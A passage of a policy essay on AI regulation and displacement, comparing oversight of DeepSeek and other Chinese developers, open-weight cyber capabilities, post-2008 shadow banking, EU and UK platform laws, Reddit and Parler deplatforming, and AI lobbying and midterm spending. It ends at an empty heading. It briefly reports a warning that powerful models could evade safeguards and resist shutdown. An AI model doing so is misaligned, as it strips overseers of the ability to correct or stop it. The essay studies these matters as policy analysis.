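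A company can also stay famous after the reason for its fame has passed. The Future of Life Institute's safety index included DeepSeek despite its low ranking at the time, but not Moonshot or MiniMax. Outsiders know little about most Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno.

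Rules that apply to a whole category of companies also reach the less famous ones. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next flagship model could slip into 2027 or later, and that Moonshot might take more than a year between major releases instead of six months. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend on such data centres more than other Chinese developers do. The restrictions may hurt both companies more than DeepSeek, which has been working with Huawei on Chinese chips.

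### How far behind open models are

Recent measurements suggest that open-weight developers catch up with the leaders in less than the year Ball expected. In its technical paper, DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best models. CAISI estimated a gap of about eight months, based on five fields including mathematics and cybersecurity.

The British institute, AISI, measured only cyber skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had put the gap at five to seven months, according to Figueiredo's (2026) *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

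During that time, developers of closed models can also block a user or add a safeguard, but nobody controls who runs a downloaded model, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains. So even if officials examine OpenAI and Anthropic perfectly, they have perhaps half a year before anyone can run a model with similar cyber skills and no safeguards.

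### Which laws bind DeepSeek

The DHS order binds agencies and puts no duty on DeepSeek. Businesses and individuals in the United States can still use its products (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). V4 is almost certainly below the computing threshold in California's SB 53. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time (aicentral, *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, 2026). By a common rule of thumb, a model that size would have to train on about 340 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, to reach the threshold, and V3 trained on only 14.8 trillion.

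V4 Pro would reach the EU's lower threshold if it was trained on about 34 trillion tokens, so it could fall on either side. Even if it falls below, the AI Act requires DeepSeek to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though it exempts open models from other paperwork. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's privacy authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and issued its order the same week. Collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou could be as hard as it has been with Clearview.

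### What the scrutiny changed

South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to revise its privacy policy before letting downloads of the app resume in April 2025. The regulator had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to be in Korean app stores.

The American order had a narrower effect. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, 18 months after R1, but that the public learned of it only in October. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, which agencies may struggle to identify if suppliers don't tell them. In Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, analyst Ma Jihua argues that Washington can keep the models out of federal agencies but can't contain them elsewhere. Global Times is Chinese state media, but he is right that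 no government can recall published weights. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, as bans spread.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that could limit future releases. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will test every model it plans to release openly without the safeguards that protect its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model equals or exceeds the best open-weight model in one of these areas, an internal ethics committee must approve the release of its weights. If it reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek will release the weights only if its assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety.

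Foreign critics had been asking for such a policy, but pressure at home may have mattered more. In September, China's standards committee had warned that powerful models could evade safeguards and resist being shut down. The policy only requires DeepSeek to record the safety margin internally, so the company can keep its evidence private. Digitimes cites a report that DeepSeek had already evaluated frontier risks without publishing the evaluation. Experts attribute such discretion to the Chinese authorities' caution about AI risks.

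Outside testers have had to work without the company's help. The Beijing group Fangcun AI tested a DeepSeek model in October through the service open to any developer, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Radio Svoboda reported in July that China wanted to restrict foreign access to Chinese models, so foreigners could lose even that option. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of its most capable models, criminals won't be able to download them, but CAISI and its British counterpart will need the company's consent to test those models.

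## Banking: what happened when rules tightened on large lenders

Opponents of the fourth premise fear that laws on large AI developers will push risky work towards companies the laws don't cover. California's SB 53 is too new to show whether this happens, but banking has a longer record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government made banks hold more capital and supervised them more closely, and banks paid large settlements over their mortgages. In the following years, much of their lending moved to shadow banks, companies that make loans but don't take deposits, so most banking rules don't apply to them.

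Shadow banks include well-known companies such as Quicken Loans, the third-largest US mortgage lender in 2015. Unlike banks, they can't lend out government-insured customer deposits, so they have to raise money from investors or other lenders. Those that make mortgages usually sell each one within weeks and use the proceeds to make another.

### Mortgages after 2008

The best-known study of this shift is *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017). It uses federal records that cover most US mortgage applications and name the lender. It also uses data on individual loans from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with weak credit. The researchers sorted the lenders into banks and shadow banks by hand.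 Shadow banks made about 30% of mortgages in 2007 and 50% in 2015. Their share of FHA loans rose from about 45% to 75%.

Online applications also improved during these years, so the timing alone doesn't show that regulation caused the shift. To separate the two causes, the researchers compared counties. Each rule change affected some banks more than others, so it also affected some counties more than others. If regulation contributed to the shift, shadow banks should have grown most where local banks were most exposed to the new rules.

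The table shows how much more shadow banks grew in a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between counties. The last column gives the growth in shadow bank lending as a percentage of all mortgage lending in the county in 2008.

| What changed for banks | Measure of a county's exposure | Extra market share (percentage points) | Extra lending |
|---|---|---|---|
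| Higher capital requirements | Rise in local banks' capital ratios, 2008–2015 | 3.4 | 3.4% |
| Stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments for a fee | Local banks' reliance on these rights in 2008 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Lawsuits arising from the crisis | Settlements by local banks | 2.0 | 6.5% |
| Closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lax regulator | Share of 2008 lending it supervised | 1.2 | 5.2% |

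For comparison, shadow banks' market share rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The timing also fits. Their share jumped in 2011 in the counties that had relied most on the lax regulator, which closed that year. It jumped in 2013 in the counties most exposed to the rule on collection rights, when regulators finalized that rule.

The lawsuits are especially relevant to AI. Banks were the targets in 98% of the cases the researchers found, partly because many of the shadow banks that had made risky loans before the crisis had gone bankrupt. New shadow banks then grew fastest where banks had paid the most. Similarly, liability for pollution seems to have moved some hazardous production to smaller firms.

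### How much of the shift regulation caused

The county comparisons show that regulation contributed, but not how much. To estimate its share, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, online shadow banks and traditional shadow banks compete for borrowers, and adjusted it each year to match actual interest rates and market shares. Online lenders were gaining customers even though they charged about 0.13 percentage points more than banks, so the researchers inferred that borrowers valued their convenience. When banks lost market share to traditional shadow banks without a matching change in price, they inferred that regulation was stopping banks from lending.

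The researchers then ran the model with one cause at a time. Shadow banks gained about 12 percentage points of the market with tighter regulation alone, and about 6 with better online lending technology alone. Those gains are roughly 60% and 30% of the actual growth, and the model doesn't explain the other 2 points. An earlier draft estimated 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*.

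The 60% is less certain than the county results because the model doesn't measure regulation directly. It attributes to regulation anything that made banks lend less without changing their prices. Sarto and Wang (2023), in *The Secular Decline in Interest Rates and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, propose another possible cause. Cheap deposits give banks a big advantage when interest rates are high, and banks lost much of it as rates fell. But rates fell nationwide, so their decline doesn't easily explain why shadow banks gained most in the counties where new rules affected banks most.

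Even if the estimate is right, most lending stayed where it was. Banks made about 70% of mortgages at the start, so a loss of 12 percentage points means regulation moved about a sixth of their mortgage business.

*Small Bank Lending in the Era of Fintech and Shadow Banks* (Begley and Srinivasan, 2022) found that the new rules fell disproportionately on the four largest banks and that small banks took over much of the lending those four gave up. These borrowers moved to less prominent lenders that bank regulators still supervised. An AI law could have the same effect if it set basic duties for every developer and stricter ones for the largest.

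### Company loans after 2013

In March 2013 US regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. They wanted banks to make fewer of the riskiest ones. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had clarified what they expected. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks.

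The delay suggests that lending moves when banks expect a rule to cost them something, not when regulators publish it. SB 53's fines are so small for a large developer that the law may move very little work. Displacement would be a greater concern if lawmakers made the law stricter.

Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks lent more carelessly than banks, but nonbanks did borrow more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending. If so, banks were still financing some of the risky loans indirectly. When a company can't repay a nonbank, the nonbank's owners lose money first, and the bank that lent to it loses only if they can't absorb the whole loss. The bank is therefore safer than if it had made the loan itself, but its supervisors now have to examine the nonbank's borrowers to know how much risk the bank is taking.

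### What supervisors can see

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published the most recent worldwide figures in its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025). The board counts as nonbanks all financial institutions except banks, central banks and public financial institutions. At the end of 2024, nonbanks held $256.8 trillion, or 51% of the world's financial assets. Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks' assets.

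These figures are a poor measure of displacement, because they include pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, and much of the growth came from rising share prices. The board also publishes a narrower measure, limited to nonbanks whose lending or investing could create the same dangers as a bank's, for example because investors could all withdraw their money at once. That measure was $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of financial assets. Even this may overstate the danger, since the board ignores existing safeguards.

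Private credit, meaning loans that nonbanks negotiate directly with companies, shows more clearly how much supervisors can miss. When the board asked its members how much private credit there was, they could identify only about $0.5 trillion, while commercial estimates range from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Part of the gap exists because some countries sent no figures, but members also lacked a standard definition of private credit and often couldn't tell whether a nonbank had made a loan itself or bought it from a bank.

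Mortgages that moved to shadow banks stayed in official records. Buchak and colleagues could count them because the federal records cover nonbank lenders as well as banks. Whether officials can still track an activity after it moves therefore depends on who has to report it. SB 53 requires reports only from developers above its computing threshold, so work that moved to developers below the threshold would disappear from the state's records.

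### Whether the new lenders are safer

Lending that moves to shadow banks may also become less dangerous. When a bank fails, the government has to repay insured depositors, and the panic can spread to other banks. A shadow bank has no depositors, so its investors should bear more of the loss. Buchak and colleagues make this point and decline to call the shift harmful. *Banking without Deposits* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) examined how shadow banks finance themselves, and later research describes them as considerably better capitalised than traditional banks. Many private-credit funds also borrow little and don't let investors withdraw whenever they like.

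The public still carries some of the risk. By 2015 shadow banks were selling nearly half their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and nearly 80% of online lenders' loans had some form of government guarantee. Shadow banks can also run short of cash, because a company that collects mortgage payments may have to pay investors out of its own funds when many homeowners stop paying at once. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, shadow banks were collecting the payments on about half of US mortgage debt.

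This defence of shadow banks doesn't transfer well to AI. It works because a bank does much of its damage by failing to repay what it owes, so whose money it borrowed matters a great deal. If an AI company's model helps someone attack a hospital, the damage is the same whether the company's money came from depositors or venture capitalists.

### When risky AI work would move

Rules on large firms are most likely to shift an activity to other firms when customers can get a close substitute elsewhere, new suppliers can enter cheaply, and customers don't mind who supplies them. US mortgages met all three conditions fairly well. A standard mortgage is much the same whoever makes it, and borrowers paid almost the same interest rate at shadow banks as at banks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy mortgages from shadow banks, so a new lender didn't need deposits.

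Less lending moves when one of the conditions fails. In a later paper, once titled "The Limits of Shadow Banks", Buchak and colleagues found that shadow banks replace banks in loans that are easy to sell, but not in loans the lender has to keep.

Training a leading AI model is more like making a loan that the lender has to keep. Few companies can obtain or pay for the chips needed for a training run at SB 53's threshold. If a law discouraged OpenAI from training a more powerful model, an obscure start-up couldn't take over the work, though another rich company might, perhaps in China. That company would probably be famous already.

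Running or adapting an open-weight model is more like making a standard mortgage. Another company has already paid for the training, much as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supply the money for mortgages. Anyone can rent chips to run DeepSeek's V4 Pro, as the US government's testers did, and many smaller models run on a personal computer. A model several months behind the best closed ones is a good enough substitute for someone writing fraudulent emails, but may not be for someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software.

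AI customers want different things from a supplier. A hospital may want a company it can call when something goes wrong, and sue if necessary. Someone who wants fake nude pictures of a classmate would prefer one that doesn't check what its users are doing. So if large developers tightened their safeguards, the users most likely to leave would be the ones the safeguards were meant to stop.

There was little sign of this in mortgages. Shadow banks' borrowers defaulted only about 0.02 percentage points more often than banks' borrowers, at least among loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But those two companies set standards for the loans they buy, whoever makes them, and there is no equivalent for what people do with an AI model they have downloaded.

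Suppose that well-known developers account for 90 of every 100 units of risk, and that a new law halves the risk of the work they keep. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens if some of their work moves to firms nobody watches.

| What moves | Risk at well-known firms | Risk elsewhere | Total risk | Well-known firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 10 | 55 | 82% |
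| A fifth of the work, as dangerous as before the law | 36 | 28 | 64 | 56% |
| A fifth of the work, now three times as dangerous | 36 | 64 | 100 | 36% |

In the middle row, displacement cancels only a fifth of the law's benefit, but the firms that outsiders watch now carry little more than half the risk. In the last row, the law achieves nothing, and almost two-thirds of the risk is at firms nobody watches. Seru (2019), one of Buchak's co-authors, argued in a lecture that judging a banking rule requires analysing its effects on banks and shadow banks together. If an AI law made OpenAI and Anthropic safer, someone who examined only those two companies could think it equally successful in all three rows.

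## Social media: large platforms and fringe sites

Social media is a second example of displacement, because people banned from a large platform can move to a smaller one that fewer outsiders watch. Facebook and YouTube have operated alongside fringe sites such as 4chan and Gab for about a decade. Europe now has two different laws for these platforms, with the EU reserving its heaviest duties for those with the most users, while Britain has tried to regulate risky sites of any size.

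### The EU's tier for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets basic rules for all online platforms, such as giving users a way to report illegal content. Stricter rules apply to any platform or search engine that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission designates it. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) lists the main additional requirements: the company must assess the risks its service poses to society, undergo independent audits, let users choose how it recommends content, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual sales, according to the Irish Examiner's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million*.

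This threshold therefore gives outsiders access, which California's AI law mostly doesn't provide. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026.

The Commission has been slow to punish anyone. Its first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstruction of researchers, so the Commission was partly punishing X for limiting outside scrutiny. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the next two fines, both on Chinese shopping sites: €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July.

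The consequences go beyond fines. Temu had to submit a plan for fixing its failings, which the Commission backed in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). The Commission has also demanded changes to the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, according to Lupa.cz's *Evropská komise bude přísněji dohlížet na ChatGPT, Reddit a Roblox*. It is too early to know whether Europeans now buy fewer unsafe toys or spend less time scrolling.

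### Telegram's user numbers

The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, just under the 45 million threshold. The Commission was in touch with the company by that May, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). Telegram has since stopped giving a figure, and its *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* claims only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" EU users as of February 2026. *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026) notes that Telegram's worldwide total has passed a billion.

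The dispute is partly about which users to count. Telegram counts users of its public channels but not members of closed groups, some of which have tens of thousands of members, according to news.at's *Leichtfried will strengere Regeln für Telegram*. The Commission has been checking the company's numbers since 2024. In August 2026 Austria asked the Commission to include closed groups and put Telegram in the stricter tier, but the Commission was still examining the matter, according to Anadolu's *Austria seeks stricter EU oversight of Telegram* (2026).

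A platform can halve its reported visitor count by choosing a different method. The pornographic video site Stripchat started from roughly 62 million visitors, subtracted the 49% who, it said, had viewed only one page, and reported 31 million. The Commission rejected the subtraction because the visitor figure already excluded most of these people. On 14 October 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may reject a platform's count if it gives sufficient reasons, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission could now challenge Telegram's count with more confidence, though it would still need evidence that the count is wrong.

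Even when a platform's user count is undisputed, stricter rules take time to apply. Meta reported in February 2025 that WhatsApp's public channels had averaged 46.8 million EU users. The Commission designated the service eleven months later and gave it until late May 2026 to comply, according to Daily Sabah's *EU says WhatsApp to face stricter rules to tackle harmful content* (2026).

WhatsApp's channels are the closest equivalent to Telegram's. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón found that WhatsApp recorded more than 194,000 moderation decisions over 180 days in 2026, compared with about 12,000 for Telegram. They caution that more decisions don't necessarily protect users better. The gap also can't be attributed to the stricter tier, because WhatsApp's extra duties applied for only the last two months of that period and its owner, Meta, already had large moderation teams.

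Telegram's fame has attracted prosecutors and regulators. French police arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, in 2024, and Australia's online safety regulator has taken the company to court over terrorist content, as Telecompaper's *Australia takes Telegram to court over terrorist content* reports. But because Telegram hasn't been designated under the DSA, it doesn't have to undergo the law's audits or assess the risks its service poses to society.

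### Small sites under British law

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to any service with links to the country, wherever its operator is based. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, set up a team for "small but risky" services. Ofcom's first investigation under the Act, in April 2025, was into a suicide forum.

Ofcom began investigating 4chan two months later. The American message board is small but notorious, so the case shows what a regulator can do about a well-known site with little to lose. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. The penalty grew to £26,000, and 4chan had still not paid it by March 2026, according to LBC's *4Chan fined £450,000 by Ofcom for not protecting children from pornography*.

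Ofcom then fined 4chan a further £520,000, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*. Most of it was for having no age checks, and the rest was for failing to assess the risk of illegal content and failing to explain how the site protects users from it. 4chan's lawyer replied with a cartoon hamster, and sent another when Ofcom renewed its demand in July, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

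On 20 October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes these figures from the political website Guido Fawkes. Ofcom itself had counted 16 fines by March. The counts may differ because a single decision can contain several fines.

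Dawes conceded that if foreign courts obstruct Ofcom, it may eventually have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". 4chan says it has no presence or operations outside the United States, and an American judge has written that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment there, where 4chan could seek the courts' protection. Both statements appear in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer. The judge's remark was not a ruling on the fines.

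The law is more effective than the unpaid fines suggest. A site that blocks British visitors no longer exposes most of them to harm, even if it never pays its fine. Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut a site off. Ofcom reports that nearly 80% of Britain's 100 most popular pornography sites now check ages. Only two of 163 nudify sites accessible from Britain did. These are different kinds of site, but the contrast suggests that the law works best on businesses with many British customers to lose.

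Ofcom also pursues obscure sites. In July it fined the operator of one, Fapello, £630,000 (McGrady, 2026, *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*). But the law's wide coverage doesn't reduce the work of investigating each operator.

### When banned communities move

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) measures what happened to two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit, a large discussion site, banned or restricted them. The Donald, a pro-Trump forum with a record of harassment and conspiracy theories, moved after Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships, moved after Reddit banned it in November 2017.

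The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one straight line to daily activity before the move and another to activity after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. They estimated the move's effect as the gap between the two lines on the date of the move. The table gives that gap and, in brackets, its size as a percentage of the daily average before the move.

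| Daily measure | The Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| New members | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |
| Active users | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Posts | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| Posts per active user | +1.1 (+31%) | +7.4 (+123%) |

A fall of more than 100% is possible because Incels had been growing quickly, so its activity by the time of the ban was well above the average for the preceding months.

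After the moves, far fewer people posted in either community, but they produced nearly as much material as before, or more. Over the full 120 days, the number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 at The Donald and from 18,100 to 2,270 at Incels. Total posts fell by only about 10% at The Donald and rose by 15% at Incels, from roughly 358,000 to 411,000. These totals include the burst of activity around each move, which the researchers excluded.

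Most members who moved don't seem to have become more active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people at The Donald and 286 at Incels who had kept the same username. Those at The Donald typically posted about 43% less than before, and those at Incels about 31% less. The new sites were busier per person because Reddit's keenest members were the ones who moved.

The evidence on whether the communities became more extreme after moving is mixed. Software rated about 2% of The Donald's posts about its main enemies, such as Democrats and leftists, as severely toxic before the move and about 3% just after. The share did not change significantly for Incels. If The Donald's posts about its enemies fell as much as its posts overall, the number of severely toxic ones dropped by about a third, even though their share rose.

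*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023), a later study also led by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, had a less encouraging result. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, which kept it offline for several weeks. The study used records of the online activity of about 113,000 Americans. Parler's removal raised the chance that an active user would visit another fringe network on a given day by about 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones. Active users' overall use of fringe networks did not fall.

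The difference probably arose because Parler's users could go straight to Gab or Rumble, whereas the Reddit groups had to persuade members to follow them to new websites. Having a close substitute available was also one of the conditions that let mortgages move from banks to shadow banks.

### Whether size pays for safety

In 2019 Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, called on the government to break up the company. Mark Zuckerberg replied that Facebook's size let it fund its safety work, on which it spent more than Twitter's entire revenue. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, also argued against a break-up in the New York Times. Zuckerberg had made a similar point about regulation in 2018, when, according to Reason, he told Congress that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to comply with more rules.

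The argument is strongest for work whose cost doesn't grow with the number of users. If software that detects terrorist videos costs $100 million to develop, a network with 2.5 billion users pays 4 cents per user, and one with 25 million pays $4.

A large platform's failures reach far more people, as critics often point out. But if the same people were divided among a hundred small networks, the total harm would depend on how often those networks failed. Size increases the harm mainly when one bad decision affects everybody at once, or when people have nowhere else to go.

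Money spent on safety may not produce it. WTOP News' *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026) reports that AliExpress, which has 193 million European users, said it had invested "substantial resources" in managing risks. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that the European Commission found too few staff checking products, and that many illegal goods stayed on sale for weeks after the company had detected them. The company had also judged its moderation by a single measure that didn't show whether banned products were reappearing. Telegram has more than a billion users and still chooses to moderate lightly. A large company can afford safety work that a small one can't, but outsiders have to test whether it is doing that work well.

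### What carries over to AI

AI regulators can expect similar arguments over thresholds, since companies also know their own computing power and revenue better than officials do. Regulators may have the same trouble collecting fines from a developer with no assets in their country.

The migration studies are less reassuring for AI. A banned community needs people to read its posts and join, so it loses influence when it loses its audience. Someone who uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack needs no audience and can switch to a model with few other users without being hindered by its small user base. The number of users is therefore a better guide to the harm a social network can do than to the harm an AI model can do.

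Outsiders can also see much more of what happens on social media than in the AI industry. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected the posts they studied from public pages, and Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón traced 19 linked propaganda channels on Telegram without the company's help. By contrast, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. Chatbot conversations are private, and developers train and test their models in-house.

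The DSA may make some of this visible. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess the service's risks to children, mental well-being and elections, among other things. But these duties apply to a service the public already uses, not to unreleased models such as one of those that attacked Hugging Face.

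## Whether large firms' political power offsets the scrutiny

Officials can easily watch a small number of AI firms, but those firms can organise against them just as easily. The case for having a few prominent firms assumes that they can't use their power to weaken the scrutiny they attract.

### Why few firms lobby well

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year, and a campaign certain to defeat it costs $20 million. If five equal firms share the industry, each would lose $200 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. With 200 equal firms, each would lose only $5 million, so they would have to share the cost, and each would do best by letting the others pay. The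 public is even harder to organise. If the rule is worth $3 billion to 300 million people, each gains $10, and hardly anyone would contact a senator for that amount.

In 1971 George Stigler, another economist, added that industries often want regulation and use it to keep competitors out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI has features that should make regulatory capture easier, including rapid change, concentrated resources and companies that know much more than their regulators.

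*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tracks US companies before and after mergers between 1999 and 2017 to test whether concentration increases lobbying. After the average merger, the combined company spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every six months, an increase of roughly 15% to 35%. The effect was stronger when the merging companies were large or in the same industry. Trade associations also spent more.

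They attribute this to rivals competing away part of what they gain from a favourable rule. Extending the study's model from two identical firms to n gives a combined profit of na²/(n + 1)², where a measures demand above cost and rises under a favourable rule. The same rule is then worth about three times as much to five firms together as to twenty.

Cowgill and colleagues also checked whether the rise in lobbying after mergers happened because politicians had begun to target the merged companies. They measured how much political risk came up in companies' quarterly calls with investors, and found no increase after mergers. Most mergers don't make a company famous, though, so this is weak evidence about political scrutiny of a company as prominent as OpenAI.

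More lobbying doesn't necessarily mean fewer rules. Law and McLaughlin's *Industry Size and Regulation* compared industries across US states and found no significant link between how concentrated an industry's employment was and how many regulatory restrictions it faced. But the study only counted restrictions, so it can't show which firms those restrictions help.

### What AI companies spend in Washington

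From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) takes its higher total of $7.5 million from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, and notes that the companies' figures aren't fully comparable because they use different accounting rules.

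The older technology companies have spent more on lobbying for years. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023, while Anthropic, which had just registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000 (Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023)).

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that such figures don't show whether a company got what it wanted, or even which side it took. According to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, AI companies have lost one of their biggest fights, over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that very little else had changed in regulation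 and that this was a result of lobbying, as the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos relays. Her explanation is hard to test, because the Trump administration favoured light rules anyway.

### What the election money bought

The companies and their investors have spent far more on elections than on lobbying. By late September 2026, a small group of AI donors had given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to two rival networks built around super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table uses figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

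| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety rules |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
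| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's high success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future and an allied group did take a risk by spending $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost.

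The best-known contest was a June primary in New York, where Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain his defeat. But other legislators may still have learned that an AI bill could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks that was the network's aim, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

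Political spending on both sides of AI regulation is the strongest evidence that leading AI companies don't act as a single lobby. In the midterms, the network that wanted stricter rules spent more than the other network and helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety and is quoted in Infobae as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But NDTV Profit notes that both networks promote AI and get most of their money from technology donors, so neither is likely to support candidates who want much less AI.

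Prominence has also made the spending a political issue. News outlets in several countries covered the July–September lobbying figures. An obscure company must file the same federal reports, but hardly anyone reads them. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Bores called an alliance with the worst of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Brockman had already withdrawn a further $25 million donation in September. This exposure affects only spending the public can see, and some political groups don't have to name their donors.

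### Weakening a rule

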